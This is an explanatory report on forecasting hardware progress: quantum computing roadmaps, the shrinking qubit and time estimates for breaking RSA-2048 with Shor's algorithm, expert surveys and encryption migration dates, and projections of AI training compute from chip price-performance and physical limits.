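Government plans have varied more. A 2024 Department of Energy roadmap expected small error-corrected computers in five to ten years, large ones in 10 to 20 and very large ones after that. The department's 2026 blueprint is more optimistic. Proctor and colleagues cite it as an example of a projection that puts scientifically transformative machines in the early 2030s. They calculate that QUOPS scores would have to grow four times as fast as before to meet that projection. Quantinuum's scores would have to double about every four months instead of every 17.

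Camps and colleagues conclude that hardware will meet the needs of many scientific problems within five to ten years, but this depends on the companies keeping to their plans. Some of the dates are also guesses, because Google gives none for its future milestones and they allowed three years for each. Palsberg and colleagues treat the targets of Quantinuum, IonQ and IBM as "aspirational rather than predictive".

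### What companies have delivered

The record of delivering quantum computing milestones appears excellent. Quantum Brief tracks 50 milestones at 21 companies and organisations, and lists 27 as delivered, 2 as slipped and 21 as announced. Of the 29 with a result, 93 percent were delivered.

The tracker is a poor guide to how reliable the forecasts are. For some delivered milestones, including Google's Willow chip, it lists the day the company unveiled the finished product as the announcement date, so there was no earlier promise to keep. Google's plans for a long-lived logical qubit and a million-qubit machine date from 2023 but have no deadline, so they can't be late. The list also includes milestones that aren't about building quantum computers, such as an encryption service from Cloudflare. For some deliveries, the only evidence is the company's own claim.

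Promises actually made in advance are more informative, and makers have kept several of the modest ones. IBM's June 2025 roadmap called for a 120-qubit Nighthawk chip that could run 7,500 gates in 2026, and IBM introduced one in September 2026. Quantinuum planned 96 qubits for Helios and built 98. Infleqtion's case is harder to judge. It planned 10 logical qubits on 8,000 physical ones for 2026. It has encoded 30 logical qubits, triple its target, but it used only 80 atoms and a code that can detect errors but not correct them, so it has arguably not delivered the machine it planned.

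Meeting these targets is little evidence that the companies will meet the later ones, because most of the planned growth comes later. IBM planned to go from 5,000 gates in 2025 to 15,000 in 2028, a threefold increase in three years, and then to 100 million in 2029, nearly 7,000 times as many in a single year. Quantinuum's plan sets a target of one error in 100,000 operations in 2027 and one in ten billion in 2029. Both jumps come from the switch to large-scale error correction, which neither company has yet made.

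The QUOPS record should give an earlier sign of whether that switch is working. Proctor and colleagues calculate that 20 to 30 logical qubits, encoded in 1,000 to 5,000 physical ones, could comfortably exceed a QUOPS score of 10,000. An encoded machine would then hold the record for the first time. Until that happens, the QUOPS trend will include only machines that compute on physical qubits, so it will contain no data on how fast error-corrected machines improve.

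## Breaking RSA-2048 and the falling requirement

Researchers keep finding ways to break RSA-2048 with smaller quantum computers, so when it becomes possible depends both on how fast hardware improves and on how fast the requirement falls. Forecasts based on QUOPS scores assume the requirement is fixed.

An RSA key contains a number N, the product of two secret primes. In RSA-2048, N is 2,048 binary digits long, or 617 decimal digits. Anyone can use the key to encrypt a message, but decrypting it requires knowing the primes, and no known method lets an ordinary computer find primes this large from N in a reasonable time. Shor's algorithm uses the fact that when successive powers of a number are divided by N, the remainders repeat in a cycle whose length often reveals the primes. A quantum computer can find this length efficiently because it works on many powers in superposition and makes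 wrong answers cancel out.

### The estimates and their assumptions

Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that the task would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a flat grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its nearest neighbours, with a gate error rate of 0.1 percent. The machine would use the surface code and complete a round of error checks every microsecond.

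Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, kept all these hardware assumptions and reduced the requirement to under a million qubits and under a week (about 898,000 qubits and five days before rounding up). The largest saving came from the algorithm. It uses an approximate form of arithmetic, introduced by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher in 2024, that needs 1,399 logical qubits instead of about 6,200. Error correction also improved, with a denser version of the surface code that stores each idle logical qubit in 430 physical qubits instead of 1,352, and a more efficient method of preparing the special states that Toffoli gates consume. The algorithm accounts for a factor of roughly 4.4 and the denser storage for roughly 2.3. The remaining factor of about two comes mainly from using less space to prepare special states.

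The number of qubits required fell 22-fold but the running time rose 15-fold, so their product fell by only a third, from 6.7 million qubit-days to 4.5 million.

The third estimate is for different hardware. In *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a machine that moves neutral atoms so that distant qubits can interact. This allows much denser error-correcting codes than the surface code. One stores 1,480 logical qubits in 7,177 physical qubits, including check qubits, which is fewer than five per logical qubit. The small designs use Gidney's 2025 circuit, so their saving in qubits comes from the codes and hardware, not from a new algorithm.

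The 10,000 in the title refers to elliptic-curve encryption, which uses shorter keys. For RSA-2048, the two smallest designs need 11,033 and 13,255 qubits. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (Sharma and Lau, 2026) puts their running times at about 110 and 25 years. Cain and colleagues also describe a machine with about 102,000 qubits that would take 97 days, but they call this estimate preliminary. It relies on performing more than a thousand Toffoli gates at once and on codes they had not yet published. All the designs assume a round of checks every millisecond, but a round took several milliseconds in a recent experiment. Cain and colleagues own shares in Oratomic, which is developing such computers.

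Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the French company Alice & Bob, estimate in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and 3.14 days. They assume another kind of hardware, cat qubits, which are superconducting circuits that strongly suppress bit flips and leave mainly phase flips to correct.

| Estimate | Physical qubits | Running time | Error rate | Round of checks | Connections | Code |
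|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Nearest neighbours | Surface code |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | 0.1% | 1 microsecond | Nearest neighbours | Surface code with denser storage |
| Cain and colleagues, small | 13,255 | 25 years | Slightly under 0.1% | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms | High-rate codes |
| Cain and colleagues, fast | 102,000 | 97 days | About 0.1% | 1 millisecond | Movable atoms | High-rate codes |
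| Pappalardo and colleagues | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05% phase flips, no bit flips | 1 microsecond | Two-layer chip | High-rate code for phase flips |

The number of qubits required depends heavily on how they are connected, even when they stay in place. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (2026) estimates the requirement at 120,820 qubits if each has permanent links to eight others. That is about an eighth of Gidney's figure for a grid in which each qubit has four neighbours.

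### What a smaller requirement is worth in years

If the number of qubits doubles every T years, a k-fold fall in the requirement brings the arrival date forward by

T × log₂ k.

A 20-fold fall in the number of qubits required is equivalent to 4.3 doublings in hardware, so it brings the date of breaking RSA-2048 forward by more years when hardware improves more slowly. The gain is about 4.3 years if qubit counts double every year, 8.6 years if they double every two years, and 11.2 years if they double every 2.6 years, which is Le Régent's rate for superconducting hardware.

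Suppose the largest suitable chip had 105 qubits in 2025, as Google's Willow does, and that the number of qubits per chip doubles every two years. Chips would then reach 20 million qubits in about 2060 and a million in about 2051.

The date moves much further if the requirement keeps falling. Let it start at R and halve every H years, while the number of qubits starts at N and doubles every T years. They meet after

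t = log₂(R/N) / (1/T + 1/H)

years. A 20-fold fall between 2019 and 2025 means a halving every 1.4 years. If that continued from a million qubits in 2025, the lines would cross in about 2036, 15 years earlier than with a fixed requirement.

But by then the requirement would be only about 4,500 physical qubits. Gidney's design uses 1,399 logical qubits, so each would have about three physical qubits, compared with 430 in his densest storage. He saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten under the same physical assumptions. The projected date of 2036 therefore depends on a qubit count too low for his design.

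Hardware forecasts can also fall. According to the book chapter *Timelines*, IBM aimed in 2020 for a million qubits by 2030, but by 2024 it was planning 100,000 by 2033. The machine planned in 2020 was 20 times too small to break RSA-2048 by the best estimate of the time. The one planned in 2024 is only about ten times too small by Gidney's 2025 estimate, so IBM's plan came closer to the requirement even though the company cut its target tenfold.

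### Matching the running times

Joining the estimates into one trend is misleading because their running times differ so much. The smallest neutral-atom design needs about 1,800 times fewer qubits than the 2019 machine, a reduction equivalent to nearly 22 years of hardware growth at a two-year doubling time. But its running time is 110 years, compared with eight hours for the 2019 machine. Few attackers would wait that long, and the machine would have to keep working throughout.

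A fairer comparison keeps the hardware assumptions the same and the running time under a day. Using Gidney's assumptions about the surface code, Sharma and Lau found a circuit that would take 16.2 hours on 3.18 million qubits. That is about a sixth of the 20 million qubits required in 2019, seven years earlier. The reduction is equivalent to 5.3 years of qubit counts doubling every two years, rather than 8.6. This slightly overstates the improvement, because the new machine takes twice as long.

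Differences in calculation methods can also look like progress. Sharma and Lau's model gives a runtime of 3.1 days for Gidney's 2025 design, while his own calculation gives 4.6 days before allowing for logical errors.

In the estimate for cat qubits, the assumption that bit flips never happen may matter more than the stated error rate. Doubling the rate of phase flips to 0.1 percent raises the requirement by only 14 percent, to 25,673 qubits. In practice, the assumption about bit flips would require a qubit to go about 100 years between them, far longer than anyone has measured. If the interval were an hour, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits.

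The projected date for a machine that could break RSA-2048 depends on which qubit count the extrapolation starts from. Cain and colleagues report fault-tolerant operations on at most about 500 qubits. If that number grows from 2026 at the 1.8-fold yearly rate that Menssen and colleagues found, it will reach 13,255 in about 2032 and 102,000 in about 2035, provided that error rates, speed and control keep pace. Starting from the 2024 record of 6,100 neutral atoms, the same rate passes 13,255 by about 2026, so by qubit count alone such a machine should already exist, but the 6,100-atom array ran no computation.

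Menssen and colleagues partly avoid this problem by plotting gate quality against qubit count, with complete machines in one corner and theoretical requirements in the other. The two groups have been moving towards each other. This is better than comparing qubit counts alone, but the chart has no axis for running time, so a machine that needs a week and one that needs decades can appear close together.

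The record of the largest number factored by a quantum computer is almost useless for forecasting, although extrapolating it would avoid separate estimates of hardware and requirements. Cook's *Extrapolating quantum factoring* lists 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012, the second with shortcuts. In a deliberately silly exercise, Cook calculates that progress of half a bit per decade would take 20,000 years to reach even a 1,024-bit key. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a more useful intermediate test, a code-breaking problem that ordinary computers can already solve but which uses all the components needed to break RSA-2048. They estimate that it would take 6,656 cat qubits and 21 minutes. A successful run would let forecasters check the assumptions years before a larger machine exists.

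### Whether the requirement will keep falling

*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) traces an apparent trend in the number of qubits required, from about a billion in 2010 to about a million in 2025, equivalent to a halving every year and a half. *Timelines* does not extrapolate such trends because they rest on a handful of points. Gidney's chart has only five earlier estimates with comparable physical assumptions, and he leaves out one from 2010 because its assumptions were too different.

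The requirement has also fallen in jumps. For years, researchers knew of no way to factor an n-bit number with fewer than 1.5n logical qubits, and many assumed that n was the minimum. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher reduced the number to slightly more than n/2. Their method needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, against 3 billion in the 2019 design, so it did not look like a practical improvement. A year later Gidney cut the method's gate count more than 100-fold and based his estimate on it. The best physical-qubit estimate alone would have shown almost no change for six years and then a 20-fold drop.

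Experts do not seem to predict the size of these jumps well either. Around 2024, the scientists consulted for *Timelines* thought a further 3- to 10-fold reduction was plausible. Gidney's 20-fold reduction exceeded that range almost at once, although the sixfold reduction at similar running times falls within it.

A grid of superconducting qubits leaves more room for improvement than the smallest neutral-atom design. Sharma and Lau's narrowest circuit uses 1,271 logical qubits. Even if perfect hardware needed only one physical qubit for each, the requirement would fall only from 11,033 to 1,271, a factor of 8.7. At a two-year doubling time, this would bring the date forward by at most 6.2 years. Cain and colleagues expect that better codes might halve their smallest requirement, but that much larger reductions would need better algorithms and lower physical error rates. The 1,271-qubit limit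 applies to known circuits, and the history of the supposed n-qubit minimum is a reason not to treat it as final.

Cain and colleagues think that better algorithms and error correction could make their fast design more than ten times faster, and that measuring and moving atoms faster could speed it up further. A forecast based only on the number of qubits would miss these improvements, which could make an impractical machine useful.

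Gate counts have also fallen quickly. In November 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues used a search guided by language models to get below a billion gates, compared with Gidney's 6.5 billion (*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, 2026). Sharma and Lau, who also used AI agents in their research, reached 0.83 billion. Both results need more logical qubits than Gidney's design. Fewer gates do not always save time. Sharma and Lau's circuit with the fewest gates takes 25.9 hours, while the 16.2-hour run needs slightly more gates. AI tools may speed up this kind of search, but two papers from one month are not enough to establish a new rate.

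The formula for two moving lines also assumes that hardware and requirements are independent, but they no longer are. According to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026), detailed resource estimates now influence which machines look plausible and which parts deserve special effort. If an estimate shows that long-distance connections lower the requirement, makers have a reason to build them, even if this slows the growth in qubit numbers. The requirement then falls partly because the hardware has changed, so counting both changes separately could exaggerate progress.

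### What the experts expect

Since 2019, the Global Risk Institute in Canada has surveyed experts every year about when a quantum computer will threaten common encryption. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) defines the milestone as breaking RSA-2048 within 24 hours. Neither Gidney's week-long computation nor any of the neutral-atom designs would meet this definition.

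| Edition | Experts | Average probability within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | Up to 31% |
| 2024 | 32 | 19% to 34% |
| 2025 | 26 | 28% to 49% |

The ranges come from pessimistic and optimistic readings of the same answers, because experts choose a band of probabilities rather than a single number. The 2024 figures and the upper 2023 figure are from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024). The latest edition, Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, also reports a probability of 51 to 70 percent within 15 years.

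Experts' estimated probability that a quantum computer will break RSA-2048 within ten years has reached a record high, but the date they expect may have moved very little. In the 2019 edition of Piani and Mosca's survey, half the experts thought a quantum computer would likely break RSA-2048 by 2035. *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* reports that half the experts in the 2025 edition put the probability within ten years at about 50 percent or more, which also suggests a date of about 2035. The ten-year window moves forward with each survey, so the probability would rise even if nobody's expected date changed. The comparison is rough because the panels differ and the latest one is small.

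The experts may also have expected the requirement to fall before it did, which would explain why the 20-fold reduction did not move their date by anywhere near 8.6 years. They had not seen the smallest neutral-atom estimate, because Cain and colleagues' paper is dated three weeks after the latest survey report. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a review on the website PostQuantum, gives the survey report's date as 9 March 2026.

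An average can also hide strong disagreement. In the 2023 edition, 24 of the 37 experts put the chance within five years below 1 percent, while one put it above 70 percent. That answer added about two percentage points to the average.

The experts are much more optimistic than the trend forecasts, which give 2039 to 2058 (Sevilla and Riedel) and about 2050 (based on Quantinuum's QUOPS scores). The disagreement does not show that either side is wrong. Experts can allow for better algorithms and a change of pace once error correction works, which a trend line through past machines leaves out, but company roadmaps can also influence them. Trend formulas did better than experts in Meng and colleagues' test on energy technologies, but those technologies had long cost records, and quantum computing has no comparable record. None of the long-range forecasts has reached its target date.

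### Migration dates

Governments have begun setting dates for phasing out vulnerable encryption, although the forecasts still disagree. Gidney cites a 2024 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets encryption standards. The draft would deprecate vulnerable systems after 2030, meaning that users should move away from them, and disallow them after 2035. The US budget office's 2026 instructions to federal agencies use the same two years.

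These dates are not predictions that a machine will exist by then. Gidney supports NIST's timetable but does not expect a sufficiently large quantum computer by 2030. He would rather not let security depend on progress being slow. The dates also make sense under much later forecasts, because attackers are already storing encrypted messages to decrypt later. A message sent in 2035 that must stay secret for 15 years needs protection until 2050, the median date in Sevilla and Riedel's forecast. If the survey's experts are right, secrets that must be kept that long are already at risk.

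RSA-2048 may also not be the first common encryption system to be broken. Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin among other things, needs shorter keys than RSA for similar security against ordinary computers, and that makes it easier for a quantum computer to break. Cain and colleagues estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take 10 days on about 26,000 atoms, compared with 97 days on 102,000 atoms for RSA-2048. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that breaking a key on the curve that Bitcoin uses would take about an hour on 29,588 cat qubits. Users of elliptic-curve encryption who rely on a forecast for RSA-2048 could therefore prepare too late, even if the forecast is accurate.

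## Projecting compute for AI from chip trends

AI forecasters also extrapolate hardware trends, and they have silicon's long record to work from. They estimate how much computation, or compute, developers will be able to use to train a model. That amount depends only partly on better chips, because developers can also buy more chips or run them for longer.

### Training compute as a product

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Suppose a developer spends M dollars on chips, each dollar buys p operations per second, training lasts T seconds, and the chips run at a share u of their peak speed. The training run then performs

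C = M × p × T × u

operations. Here p is the chips' price-performance and u is their utilization. Taking logarithms gives

log C = log M + log p + log T + log u,

so the growth rates add. If spending doubles every year and price-performance every two years, compute grows by 1.5 doublings a year, or 2.8-fold.

Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) widely used for AI, cost about $26,000 in 2025, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. It performs up to 989 trillion 16-bit floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. A developer that trained a model on 100,000 H100s, worth $2.6 billion, for 100 days at a third of peak speed would use about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

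Rising utilization can't drive growth for long. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* puts utilization at 20 to 70 percent in AI training, and a developer who starts at a third can at most triple it before reaching 100 percent. Training time also has a practical limit, since a run that lasts for years ends on outdated chips. Sustained growth therefore has to come from higher spending and better price-performance.

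Some forecasts spread a chip's price over its working life and charge each training run only for the time it uses. A 100-day run on a chip that lasts five years then costs about 5 percent of the chip's price. Longer runs cost more under this method, so training time is no longer a separate factor in the forecast.

Measured price-performance also depends on what the forecaster counts. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses peak speed at 32-bit precision and only the purchase price. AI training normally uses lower-precision numbers, which chips process faster, but its full cost also includes electricity, cooling and buildings.

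### Cotra's 2020 assumptions

The best-known forecast of this kind is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when developers could afford to train a "transformative" model, one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. To estimate the compute required, she compared AI training with the human brain and with evolution. For models built like the neural networks of 2020, her median estimates ran from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP. She then projected how much compute the largest project could buy.

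Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years until it levelled off near 10²⁴. She also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary of her report, spending would then double every two years, up to a cap of 1 percent of the largest economy's GDP.

Cotra's ceiling on price-performance was a guess. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021), she said that hardware had improved by 12 orders of magnitude in 75 years, and she assumed half as many over the next 80. Progress seemed to be slowing, but she thought optical computing or other techniques might keep it going. New chip technologies were therefore a reason to set the ceiling higher, but she did not model when they would arrive or how fast they would improve. She also thought the ceiling mattered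 less than the growth rate, because her trends levelled off after 2060, later than her median date of 2050 for transformative AI.

For the nearer term, she built up the improvement from its causes. According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, she expected about a 144-fold gain over some 20 years:

| Source of improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| More efficient transistors | 3 |
| Chips designed for deep learning, including lower precision | 6 |
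| Research costs spread over longer-lived designs | 2 |
| Chips that stay in use longer | 2 |
| Larger-scale production, specialisation and optimisation | 2 |

That is one doubling every 2.8 years, and better transistors account for less than a quarter of the doublings. The last three gains are larger if progress slows, because manufacturers can then sell one design for years. Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind.

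Her starting value was somewhat low. An H100 that cost $26,000, ran for three years at a third of its peak speed and used $1,800 of electricity would deliver about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly three times what she assumed for 2025. Including the cost of servers, networking and buildings would narrow the gap.

Cotra's forecast now looks too late mainly because of algorithms rather than hardware. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) describes how John Crox compared Epoch's figures with the assumptions of Cotra and of Tom Davidson, who had updated her model. Both were close on spending and price-performance. They had expected effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Algorithms improved 3-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.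 The rest came from physical compute, partly because neither model allowed for longer training runs.

### Epoch AI's measurements

Price-performance has improved faster than Cotra assumed, at least recently. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covered GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's newer series divides the total performance of the AI chips sold each quarter by the money spent on them.

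| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance, all GPUs | 2006 to 2021 | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Price-performance, GPUs used for machine learning | 2006 to 2021 | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Price-performance, AI chips sold | 2023 to 2025 | 49% (90% interval 36% to 66%) | 1.7 years (1.4 to 2.3) |
| Energy efficiency, GPUs at 32-bit precision | about 15 years to 2023 | 29% | 2.7 years |
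| Compute in the largest training runs | 2020 to 2025 | 260% | 6.5 months |

Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years gives a 16-fold improvement over ten years, while the latest estimate gives a 59-fold improvement. Even the longest doubling time in Epoch's interval, 2.3 years, is shorter than Cotra's.

Three years of sales are a short record, though, and the growth was uneven. Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The 49 percent figure therefore depends heavily on one product change, but a longer comparison supports it. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, offers about 37 times the performance per dollar of the P100 in 2016, or one doubling every 1.7 years.

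The newer series multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that performs twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score, so the 49 percent doesn't include the simplest gain from lower precision. The series also measures peak performance, which real programs may not reach.

Prices complicate comparisons between chipmakers. By Epoch's measure, Google's TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025. But Google designs its own chips and pays close to the cost of making them, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. A buyer who switches from Nvidia's chips to Google's can therefore get more compute per dollar without any improvement in technology.

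The figure for training compute comes from Crox's comparison, which used Epoch's data for 2020 to 2025 and companies' plans. Astral Codex Ten gives no uncertainty range for the figure.

### How much came from better chips

Epoch's sales data show how much of the recent growth came from better chips. The dollar amounts below are adjusted for inflation.

| | First quarter of 2023 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Increase | Doublings |
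|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | $3.8 billion | $60.1 billion | 16-fold | 4.0 |
| Performance per dollar (H100 in 2025 = 1) | 0.92 | 2.3 | 2.5-fold | 1.3 |
| Compute sold | | | 40-fold | 5.3 |

Higher spending accounts for 75% of the doublings and better price-performance for 25%. If spending had stayed at its 2023 level, buyers would have received 2.5 times as much compute per quarter instead of 40 times.

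The split is similar for the largest training runs. If their compute grows 3.6-fold a year and price-performance grows by 49 percent, better chips account for 31 percent of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Epoch's interval for price-performance gives a range of 24 to 40 percent. The remaining growth, about 2.4-fold a year, comes from larger budgets, longer runs and better utilization. These estimates are rough because the two growth rates cover different periods.

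Growth in the world's supply of AI compute has kept up with a bullish projection from 2025. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the supply would grow 2.25-fold a year for three years, from the equivalent of 10 million H100s to 100 million. That rate would add the equivalent of 12.5 million H100s in the first year. Epoch's figures imply that chip makers sold the equivalent of about 15.7 million in 2025, although some of those chips may not have been running by the end of the year.

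Spending can't keep growing this fast for long. Buyers were spending about $240 billion a year on AI chips by the end of 2025, and another 16-fold increase would bring that to about $3.8 trillion a year.

### A limit based on transistor size

Price-performance may also stop growing if silicon chips reach physical limits. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled this in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* (2022). In their data on 1,948 GPUs, transistor size and the number of processing cores explained almost all past progress. In their model, both trends continue until they reach a limit. Transistors stop shrinking at around 0.7 to 3 nanometres, where 0.7 is roughly the size of a silicon atom. After that, designers can still add cores by using fewer transistors for each, until a core becomes too small to work well.

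In 1,000 simulations, the median date for reaching the limit was 2030 for transistor size and 2033 for the number of cores. Simulated GPU performance levelled off between 2027 and 2035, at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 32-bit arithmetic. The model leaves out chips with stacked layers of transistors, new computing technologies and any slowdown in research before the limits are reached.

The H100 already performs nearly 10¹⁵ operations per second, but only in special circuits that multiply matrices of 16-bit numbers. The model excludes those circuits. Even if 32-bit performance levels off when the model predicts, AI chips can keep improving at the work developers buy them for.

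The model's measure of transistor size is also indirect, because it uses the names of manufacturing generations, such as "3 nanometres". *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) reports that the gates of neighbouring transistors in that generation are about 48 nanometres apart. In the industry's 2022 roadmap, this distance falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. If spacing shrank equally in both directions, 1.6 times as many transistors would fit into the same area. Density could therefore stop rising long before any part of a transistor is as small as an atom.

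The GPU model also gives its limit as 10²² to 10²³ FLOP per dollar, but this appears to be a mistake. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 10²² to 10²³ operations in three years, so the figure is for a whole GPU. At $26,000 per chip, a dollar would buy about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is at most ten times Cotra's starting value, although hers is for the faster arithmetic used in AI.

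### A limit based on energy

Ho and colleagues estimated a different limit, the number of operations a conventional chip could ever perform with one joule of energy. Nearly all processors use CMOS circuits, which consume energy mainly by switching transistors and charging the wires between them. For one operation, the energy is

E = Q × N + c × L × N × V²,

where Q is the energy to switch a transistor, N the number of transistors switched, c the capacitance of a wire per unit of length, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. The formula assumes one wire for each switched transistor.

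Ho and colleagues estimated a plausible range for the best achievable value of each quantity. For instance, an operation on 4-bit numbers might require 30 to 3,000 transistors to switch. They combined the ranges to get a central estimate of the limit, 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The energy for a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so the limit for 16-bit numbers is about 16 times lower, or 2.9 × 10¹⁴. That is about 200 times the 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule that the H100 performs.

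One standard deviation in the estimated limit is a factor of five, which gives an efficiency gain of roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years from 2023, chips would reach the central estimate of the limit in about 2044, with a range of 2038 to 2050.

The estimate assumes that each switch turns nearly all the stored energy into heat, as in today's chips. Reversible circuits, also called adiabatic, could recover some of this energy but would require a substantial redesign. The limit also doesn't apply to optical or analog computing, or to designs that compute inside memory.

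So far, electricity has cost buyers less than the chips themselves. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Even if the chip had been free, a dollar would have bought only 11 times as much compute, because the buyer would still have had to pay for electricity. If hardware costs per operation halve every 1.7 years while energy costs halve every 2.7 years, electricity will cost as much as the hardware by about 2038. After that, compute per dollar can't improve much faster than energy efficiency unless power gets cheaper.

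Cotra's ceiling looks too high for conventional chips. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 36 million joules, enough for 1.7 × 10²³ 4-bit operations at the central estimate of the efficiency limit. Her ceiling is six times higher than that, although this calculation already assumes that the hardware costs nothing and never sits idle. Reaching her ceiling would probably require cheaper electricity or one of the new technologies she had in mind.

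The limit would also rule out Cotra's largest training runs. Ho and colleagues think that runs beyond 10³⁵ FLOP would probably require radical changes such as adiabatic computing. At their central estimate of the limit, 10³⁵ operations would use nearly $600 billion of electricity. Cotra estimated that training a model that has to learn from tasks lasting months or years would take about 100 times as many operations, before allowing for better algorithms.

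### Whether a successor takes over

Some analysts expect another technology to continue the trend. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* argues that as silicon nears its limits, the industry won't be able to advance without new methods. It suggests optical chips or neuromorphic chips, which imitate features of the brain, but considers both years away from broad commercial use. *Transformative AI and Compute* also expects the industry to switch once an alternative becomes cheaper and more efficient. This is Kurzweil's succession argument, which doesn't guarantee that a successor will be ready in time.

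A plateau would help a successor to silicon, since a device in development would no longer lose its lead to improving silicon chips. But if the plateau came in the 2040s, silicon chips would by then be perhaps 200 times as efficient as the H100, and a new technology would have to beat those later chips.

### Getting more from silicon

Silicon chips may also improve further than the limits on transistor size suggest. *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* (Veedrac, 2021) disputes the common view that Moore's law is finished. According to Epoch AI, Veedrac thinks chip makers could still increase transistor density 20- to 100-fold, depending on how well they can stack layers of circuits. At one doubling every two years, that would take 9 to 13 years. Stacking also concentrates heat, and shrinking transistors no longer offsets this because Dennard scaling has ended.

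Specialised chips can also improve efficiency. *Transformative AI and Compute* compares AI with Bitcoin mining, where chips built for a single calculation are orders of magnitude more efficient than general-purpose processors. Specialising chips for AI is harder because its algorithms keep changing, so a chip built for one kind of model may be of little use for the next.

Transistor counts suggest how much chips could gain from specialisation. Ho and colleagues estimate that the H100 devotes at least a third of its 80 billion transistors to 16-bit arithmetic. That is about 49,000 for each operation it performs per clock cycle, while a simple 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. Removing all the overhead would give about a tenfold improvement, or less than six years of progress at Epoch's latest rate. No practical chip could remove all of it, because the multipliers must be supplied with data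 and instructions.

Lower precision has a similar limit. Going from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers could allow up to 16 times as many operations per joule, if models still train well. After that, designers can halve the bit count only twice more before reaching one bit. These methods could extend the trend by years, perhaps by more than a decade together, but developers can use each only once.

### When spending stops growing

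Growth in AI compute could slow sharply even if chips keep improving. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 essay, projects that training systems will cost $140 billion each in 2028 and $770 billion by 2030 if the trend continues. It argues that the 2030 systems are unlikely to be funded unless AI has become much more capable by then. Once funding levels off, growth in training compute would drop from 3.55-fold a year to 1.4-fold, the rate at which price-performance improves. Training compute would rise about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

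The length of this slower period depends on the hardware trend. At Epoch's latest rate of 49 percent a year, a 2,000-fold increase would take 19 years, with a range of 15 to 25. At the older rate for all GPUs, it would take 27 years.

Even these estimates may be too optimistic, because research budgets will probably stop growing when spending on chips does. Suppose research effort stays constant and its productivity keeps halving about every ten years, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for transistor counts. Price-performance that initially grows 1.4-fold a year would then improve only about 50-fold in 22 years. This calculation may be too pessimistic, since research productivity might fall more slowly when progress is slower, but it shows that spending and price-performance are not independent.

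The big AI companies may also be short of time rather than money. Asterisk's *Moore’s law may be coming to an end* points out that training compute should then grow with the speed of each chip. Cheaper chips would help less than faster ones, and a plateau in chip performance would slow the companies down even if they could afford more hardware.

The limits of silicon will probably come too late to affect when human-level AI arrives, according to Astral Codex Ten. With Epoch's growth rates, Davidson's model predicts human-level AI in 2030. That is also the GPU model's median year for transistors to stop shrinking, and it is well before the energy-efficiency limit implied by the CMOS estimate. By contrast, under Cotra's original median of 2050, about 20 of the 30 years of hardware progress would have come after the GPU model's limit.

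## Whether quantum hardware trends would add to compute for AI

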